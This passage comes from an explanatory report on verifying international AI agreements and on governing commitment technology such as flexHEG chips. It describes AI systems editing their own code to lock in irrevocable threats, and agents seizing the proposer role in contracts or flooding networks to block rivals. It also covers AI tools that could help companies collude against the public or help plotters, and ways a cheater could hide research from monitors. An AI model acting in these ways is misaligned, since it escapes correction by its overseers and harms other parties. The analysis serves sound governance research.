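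The scheme would also be intrusive. Foreign officials would read companies' training code, visit private data centres and perhaps monitor researchers' jobs and whereabouts. The draft allows lighter physical access at sensitive sites, but a military data centre without real checks would be an obvious place to hide a forbidden project. Technical studies cannot settle whether governments would accept this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, assesses whether checks on chips would work but does not address legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

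The agreement would also concentrate power. The United States and China could amend it by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. Countries outside the council would have to trust the two rivals not to use the rules to preserve their joint lead. Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects who already has power over AI, and that the council could admit more members.

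Whether the draft is worth accepting depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe seems. For someone who shares the drafters' fears, the main alternative is a disaster, so even an intrusive and leaky agreement looks good. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 would not accept foreign inspectors and the threat of air strikes to reduce it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign.

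### How better algorithms erode the limits

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a limit would have to shrink at the same rate to keep its meaning. After *t* years, the equivalent of the original limit would be

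10²⁴ / 3ᵗ operations.

| Years after signing | A run of 10²⁴ is as good as an original run of | Limit that would hold capability constant | Equivalent of 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 16 |
| **1** | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| **2** | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| **3** | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| **5** | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

By the third year, inspectors would have to monitor single chips, and eventually ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' progress at the average rate. A limit on computing power might erode more slowly than this for small clusters, because some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. But the limit probably wouldn't last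 on its own, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well.

### Checking limits on research

Research is much easier to hide than a large training run. Scher cites a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett, who found that developers made about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. The draft agreement would leave clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored.

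However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Scher would therefore have inspectors review the code of every sizeable training run on monitored chips to look for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might still discover a new method, but it could not use it on the world's largest clusters without showing it to the inspectors. To keep the method hidden, the team would need a secret data centre.

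Scher's list of 28 possible measures includes several for known companies:

- an AI system reads all the company's code and tells inspectors only whether it found forbidden research;
- filters look for such research in what users ask AI models to do;
- at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that none is under way;
- outsiders test new models, because an unexplained improvement suggests that somebody has broken the limits on research or computing power.

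A statement from employees would be easy to obtain, but a skilled cheat could get around it. Automated code review would protect secrets better than human inspection, but inspectors would still have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the system. An improvement in test scores can justify an investigation but cannot prove a breach, because evaluators can't reliably predict how capable a model should be.

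Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, which is a manageable number to watch for now. He expects most people to obey a criminal law, and guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold improvement in efficiency would take 21 years at 10% of the effort and 210 years at 1%, instead of about two. Scher calls his estimate speculative, and progress might slow less than that, because the people who carried on could be unusually able or have government backing.

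AI systems that do research themselves would remove much of this protection. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts, leaving fewer people to interview and fewer who might inform on it. Scher therefore considers hidden data centres the hardest problem, and is unsure how well states could verify limits on research. He also warns that governments could use the same tools to suppress political opponents or legitimate science.

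### Less demanding agreements

States could start with agreements that are easier to check. Harack and colleagues compare several kinds.

| Agreement | Can states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| **Share knowledge of AI risks** | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| **Share AI chips** | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
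| **Pool resources for a common goal** | Yes | Yes |
| **Detect and respond to AI emergencies** | No | Maybe |
| **Regulate computation in data centres** | No | Yes |
| **Regulate AI-enabled weapons** | Very limited | Limited |

Pooling resources is easy to verify because a joint institution normally shows its members how it uses what they contribute. Weapons are very hard to verify because they move around and armies keep secret how the weapons work.

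States can regulate data centres without halting AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that states may deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating the risks to international security. Even this rule would need much of the equipment described above, because the verifier must know that the model in use is the one that passed the evaluation.

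The five-year estimate depends on governments paying for the work. When the UN board asked experts about building checks into AI hardware, some thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while others thought it was impossible. Five years is also a long time to delay a limit on computing power, because at the historical rate the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 243 over that period.

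The UN board describes a simpler scheme that is already technically feasible. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access. A developer could avoid this check by renting chips in a country outside the scheme or by using its own. MIRI's plan for reaching its full agreement includes a similar early step, in which the United States and China would warn each other before large training runs.

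## Keeping commitment technology itself within limits

Technology that lets rivals verify a developer's promises can also make its threats credible. A developer that can prove it will stop training if others stop could use the same device to prove that it will never stop, leaving the others to back down. Game theorists study this use of commitment with the game of chicken.

### The game of chicken

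Two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves they crash.

| | Other yields | Other holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Holds firm** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the game between two developers, racing was the better choice whatever the rival did. In chicken, a driver does best to hold firm if the other will yield, and to yield if the other won't. If neither driver can commit in advance, one stable outcome is for each to hold firm at random 10% of the time. They then crash in 1% of games, and each loses an average of 0.1 per game.

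Now suppose one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other. The other driver can now get only −1 or −10, and so yields, which gives the first driver +1. If both throw out their wheels before seeing the other do it, both get −10.

Suppose a driver thinks there is a probability *b* that the other driver has already bound itself out of sight. If the other driver has not, it will see the new commitment and yield. The average payoff is then 1 − 11*b* for binding and −*b* for waiting, assuming two unbound drivers both yield. Binding is better whenever *b* is below 10%, so two drivers who each put the chance at 5% will both bind themselves and crash.

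DiGiovanni (2026) describes the same accident between AI systems in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Two systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before learning that their demands total 120%. Two AI companies could make a similar mistake if each bound itself to keep all its chips running until the other had switched off half.

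### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, generalised the problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in, and it gives in to credible threats itself unless it thinks doing so will invite more. An agent that commits first can therefore control one that commits later. The order depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment while still free to adapt, not necessarily on which commits earlier in time.

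Agents that can make binding commitments would all do better if they first learned more about the world and each other, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. They may therefore bind themselves before they know enough to choose well. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullies severely. Years later they meet and discover that they define bullying differently. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand beyond the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two standard rules for dividing the gains from an agreement, and they can give different answers.

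Suppose that A and B get nothing unless they agree. B can get at most 100, which leaves A with 50. Each further unit for A reduces B's amount by two, so A can also get at most 100. The Nash rule picks the division with the largest product, which is 50 for A and 100 for B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, so each gets about 67. If A has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B to the Nash rule, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and both are committed to fight.

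One objection to worrying about commitment races is that systems clever enough to be dangerous would foresee the problem. Kokotajlo replies that systems are under pressure to commit before they become that clever. Another objection is that ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people can't give themselves lifelong resolve at will, while an AI system could edit its own code to do so, and that some systems may be too powerful to fear retaliation. A third is that a system rash enough to accept the argument for committing now may accept so many other bad arguments that it could do little harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he is certain that the stakes justify much more thought.

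Leskelä gives a reason to expect more binding promises than binding threats. Verifying a complicated commitment usually takes effort from both sides. Someone who stands to gain from a promise will make that effort, but the target of a threat can refuse. Crude devices are an exception because anyone can understand them at a glance, and they work well for destructive threats but poorly for complex trades. Limits on commitment technology therefore matter most for the simplest devices.

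### Agreements that do not depend on who would have won

Two drivers could agree to toss a coin over who yields, which would give each 0 on average. But a driver who expects to win without the toss, and so get +1, will refuse, and both may expect to win. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study joint commitments that avoid this disagreement. A safe Pareto improvement leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have played.

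In their example, Player 2 has a third option, to concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it, because swerving always gives Player 2 a higher payoff. But 8 is more than the two can get together in any other way, so both can gain if they agree to use this option and share the payoff. Each player secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they bind themselves in advance to act on the result.

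| What they write | Original payoffs | What they have agreed to do | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves** | 5, 1 | Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares** | 1, 5 | Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 4 | 4, 4 |
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |

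Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are the same, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players would make the same choices. Since no original payoff exceeds 5, nobody ends up worse off, including a player who was right to expect to win. The agreement has to keep a real risk of a crash, because otherwise daring would be safe and both players would dare.

This work is still at the research stage. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports a February workshop on how AI companies might make such agreements more likely. DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, could first lock in commitments that rule out these agreements.

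### Threats, plots and mistakes

Commitment can also help criminals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ransomware, in which hackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. A device that lets the hackers prove they will restore the files after payment would make the extortion more effective, because the victim would have more reason to pay. Hammond and colleagues also expect that credible threats could encourage brinkmanship, in which each side deliberately raises a shared danger until the other backs down.

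Unequal access to commitment technology would matter even if nobody used it for crime. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) foresees an arms race among AI assistants, in which those that can commit more credibly get what their users want, possibly at other people's expense.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* considers AI tools that help groups confidentially negotiate agreements and hold each other to them. Forethought warns that AI companies could use these tools to collude against the public, and small groups could use them to run crime rings or plan a coup. Plotters struggle mainly to trust each other, since any recruit may inform on the rest or fail to act. An assurance contract, under which no one has to act until enough others have joined, would help mutinous officers as much as cautious AI developers. Forethought still thinks careful work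 on some of these tools would do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could use them to coordinate against plotters, but it calls the question open.

A well-meant commitment can still misfire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Hammond and colleagues, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. A human override therefore provides only limited protection. Parties who want to deter others also have a reason to remove the override, because a threat is less credible if someone can call it off. When many commitments depend on one another, one mistaken trigger can set off the rest.

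### What blockchains have shown

Strangers on blockchains already rely on automatic commitment devices when large sums are at stake. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) drew lessons for AI from these devices in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*. Most of the team worked for blockchain organisations or investors, and they recommend blockchains as a testing ground for AI agents, but much of what they report about the devices is unflattering.

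A transaction on a blockchain commits a user to trade on stated terms. It takes effect when a block producer, who assembles the next batch of transactions, adds it to the record. The producer sees the waiting transactions first and chooses their order. If a user offers to buy 1,000 tokens at up to $10.50 each when the price is $10, the producer can buy first and push the price up, let the user buy at $10.50, and then sell at the higher price. This can cost the user up to $500, even though the blockchain carried out every commitment exactly as written. If developers exchanged binding commitments through an intermediary, the intermediary could also profit from seeing them early.

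Whoever proposes the terms of a contract may take nearly all the gains. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which one AI agent learned to offer contracts that gave it almost everything and left the others barely better off than with no contract. They expect deployed agents to compete for the role of proposer, for example by flooding a network so that rivals' commitments never arrive.

Most of these devices detect and penalise cheating, because preventing it entirely still takes too much computation. Penalties work badly when the gain from cheating is usually small but occasionally enormous, and Sun and colleagues cite $20 million in losses from attacks that exploited such imbalances. A bond set years earlier might therefore not restrain a developer close to building superintelligence. A mathematical proof that a program had run as promised would remove the need for a penalty, but in 2023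 producing such a proof for a small language model multiplied the running time by 10 to 20.

### Who may change a device's rules

The rule-makers for a flexHEG would have more power than a block producer, because they could slow down or stop other people's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a small set of approvers, probably major states, who must all sign each rule change. Unanimity makes it hard for any one state to use the rules for its own political ends, but it also lets the approver least worried about AI block every new restriction.

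Voting would prevent that. Suppose member states have ten votes between them and a new rule needs seven. Seven votes could pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one country. To protect themselves, major states would probably insist on four votes each, which would again give each of them a veto.

Because the rules expire unless the approvers renew them, an approver could also stop every chip by refusing to sign. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules would have a strong reason to refuse. The proposal therefore lets some fraction of the approvers extend the existing rules unchanged. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. If two of three approvers had to sign, no state could stop every chip or secretly extend the old rules alone, but any two could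 coerce the third.

Chip owners need protection from governments as well. One option is to let a chip run with an operating licence from any one of several states. The states could then disable the chip only if all of them refused to license it.

The designers would also like to rule out some future rules, such as any that single out one country, but they doubt that anyone can define such rules precisely enough for a chip to block them. A ratchet, which only allows rules to be loosened, is easier to build. It would suit a strict regime that governments adopted after an accident and relaxed as they learned more, but it would also prevent them from closing loopholes.

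### Uses that nobody can take away

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip whose licence or rules have expired could fall back on a permanent baseline instead of shutting down. They compare the baseline to a bill of rights. It would allow two kinds of use:

- any computation on a group of chips too small to do anything highly dangerous, with a link to the outside too slow for it to join a larger cluster;
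- particular jobs that the authorities have approved as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards.

A government could not later withdraw these permissions to punish a critic or a foreign customer. The baseline would also weaken an approver's threat to withhold its signature, because ordinary services would keep running. Petrie and colleagues note that most chips serving customers might then never need a licence, and only developers would have to apply.

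But permanence would also preserve mistakes, because the authorities could not reliably make owners update the baseline to close a loophole. People may discover that an approved model is dangerous years after its release, and better algorithms would steadily increase what a small cluster could do. Approvals should probably need several states' signatures, since a state that could approve jobs by itself could exempt its own projects from an international limit. Approvals could also last ten years instead of being permanent, which would give owners less security but let the authorities correct a mistake eventually. Petrie and colleagues expect a baseline to be very hard to build, so early devices may not have one.

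### Applying the same instruments to the makers

Little has been written about how to govern the makers and adopters of commitment technology. The rules below are an illustrative combination, though several adapt published ideas.

| Instrument | Rule | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| **Milestone** | Skilled attackers have tested the device, and its makers have fixed the flaws | Petrie and colleagues, for flexHEG |
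| **Milestone** | The device has worked in low-stakes trials | Forethought, for AI negotiators and arbitrators |
| **Milestone** | The parties have rehearsed ending a commitment early | No published source |
| **Automatic limit** | The first commitments last a month, and later ones may last longer | Adapted from the flexHEG schedule for firmware updates |
| **Automatic limit** | One commitment can tie up only so much money or computing power | No published source |
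| **Automatic limit** | No irreversible commitments where a mistake could be catastrophic, as with nuclear weapons | Adapted from Hammond and colleagues |
| **Disclosure** | A commitment binds only after a public notice period | No published source |

Forethought suggests modest trials. For example, an office could let AI negotiators agree on the temperature, or an arbitration firm could run an automated arbitrator alongside a human one whose decision counts. The law already limits some commitments. California does not let an employer hold someone to a personal service contract for more than seven years. In England, a lender that takes a company's assets as security generally must register the security within 21 days or lose its priority over other creditors if the company fails.

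A notice period addresses the danger of unseen commitments. Suppose each commitment takes effect 30 days after its announcement, and incompatible commitments announced within that time suspend each other. In the game of chicken, a driver who saw the other's announcement could respond with a conflicting one, and both would remain free to swerve, so neither would gain by announcing first. But a party could block a useful commitment by announcing a sham conflict, so someone would have to judge which conflicts were genuine. The rule also would not cover a device built in secret.

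Disclosure also does little against extortion, since blackmailers want their victims to know about the threat. Threats need an outright ban. No court would enforce a kidnapper's contract to kill a hostage, but an automatic device would carry it out unless its makers had prevented such uses. Leskelä suggests that an arbitrator built jointly by AI systems could apply basic rules against aggression. She expects the systems to accept these rules because extortion makes the group worse off overall.

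### A staged plan from trial to full use

Suppose two developers want to use flexHEG chips to limit the size of each other's training runs, with each eventually binding 100,000 chips. The following plan is illustrative.

| Stage | Chips bound at each developer | Longest commitment | Time at this stage | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shadow trial** | None; the device only records what it would have blocked | None | 3 months | No wrong blocks in 3,000 lawful jobs |
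| **Small trial** | 100 | 1 week | 3 months | Hired attackers fail, and a rehearsed exit works |
| **Wider trial** | 5,000 | 1 month | 6 months | Outside reviewers can explain every fault |
| **Full use** | 100,000 | 6 months | Indefinite | None |

If the device makes no mistakes in 3,000 jobs, the developers can be 95% confident that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of such jobs. At 100,000 jobs a month, it could still wrongly block almost 100, so the developers would need a quick way to appeal.

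If a chip earns $50 a day, a faulty rule that stopped every bound chip for the whole commitment period would cost each developer $35,000 in the small trial, $7.5 million in the wider trial and $900 million in full use. Full use needs an emergency exit because the possible loss is 120 times larger than in the wider trial. Two out of three outside trustees could suspend the limit for 72 hours, with published reasons. The suspension would free both developers' chips at the same time, so neither would gain an advantage.

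Some restrictions would take effect automatically. If a trial failed to meet its condition, the developers would stay at that stage. If somebody found a serious flaw during full use, new commitments would be subject again to the limits of the wider trial until the developers had fixed it.

Trials have a weakness like the one Leskelä identified in reputation. Someone who finds a flaw while only 100 chips are at stake can report it for a reward, or wait to exploit it until 100,000 chips depend on the device. The reward may not be enough if the flaw would be worth more later. Trials are therefore better at finding accidental faults than at finding flaws that an attacker has a reason to hide.

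### Who binds the people in charge?

A sceptic could object that every safeguard needs another. The device binds the developers and the approvers control the device, but something must also bind the approvers. If that is another supervisor, something must bind the supervisor too.

If three rival states must all sign a rule change, each can stop the other two from abusing the device. This arrangement fails when all three gain at the expense of countries whose signatures aren't required. Under the flexHEG proposal, a bloc of smaller states could act as one approver, which would partly address this problem.

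Enough people acting together can override almost any commitment device, as Ethereum's users showed after the theft from The DAO. Designers can only decide how many people an override requires and how openly they must act. Loosening a limit on dangerous training should require more people than suspending a faulty rule for three days.

Forethought suggests AI tools, which it calls charter tech, to help people foresee how a set of rules could go wrong. Such a tool would analyze a draft constitution, company charter or treaty, predict how power would shift under it, and look for ways someone could capture the institution. Drafters could use it before a commitment device took effect. Someone trying to capture the institution could use the same analysis to find the weakest rule, so Forethought would want everyone to have access.

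### Firmness against correction

A firmer device does not always make an agreement more stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models two blocs that have agreed to restrain AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. Winning a race is worth *W*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and otherwise the bloc that broke the agreement first wins with probability *w*. The agreement is stable when

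*W* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, *w* must stay below about 74%. When the blocs only verify each other's conduct, the victim of a breach can start racing as soon as it discovers the breach. The first to break the agreement then wins little more than half the time, and breaking it is worth about 0.7. If the chips enforce the rules instead, and one bloc has secretly learned to remove the restriction, the other bloc's chips remain restricted while that bloc looks for a way out. If this delay raised *w* to 90%, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.2, so the stricter enforcement would have made cheating worthwhile.

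These results depend heavily on how much each bloc wants to win. If winning is worth 2, *w* must stay below 56%. Verification without enforcement also carries its own risk, because both blocs keep large stocks of unrestricted chips and a breakdown could start a very fast race.

Hammond and colleagues recommend research on AI agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. A right to renegotiate would let the parties correct mistakes, but it would also let a stronger party press a weaker one to give up its protection. Requiring both parties and an independent trustee to agree would make such pressure harder to apply but would also slow corrections.

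### The cost of waiting

The staged plan takes a year to reach full use, and in that time the length of task that AI models can complete would grow eightfold if it kept doubling every four months. Forethought thinks that some coordination technology may be close to necessary for a safe transition to powerful AI, because competition will otherwise push developers to race. It also expects others to build these tools anyway, with less thought for misuse. A lack of commitment can be dangerous too. Hammond and colleagues cite the hypothesis that Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing power, which Russia could not credibly promise to limit.

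The case for moving quickly is much stronger for devices that only report what a chip has done than for devices that make threats irrevocable. A reporting device gives governments little new power to coerce anyone, and a fault in it need not stop anybody's work, so developers could adopt it as soon as it passed a security review.

Developers who urgently needed a binding limit could also skip the wider trial and bind all 100,000 chips for one month at a time. A faulty rule could then cost each developer at most $150 million instead of $900 million before it expired, but neither would have more than a month's assurance about the other.
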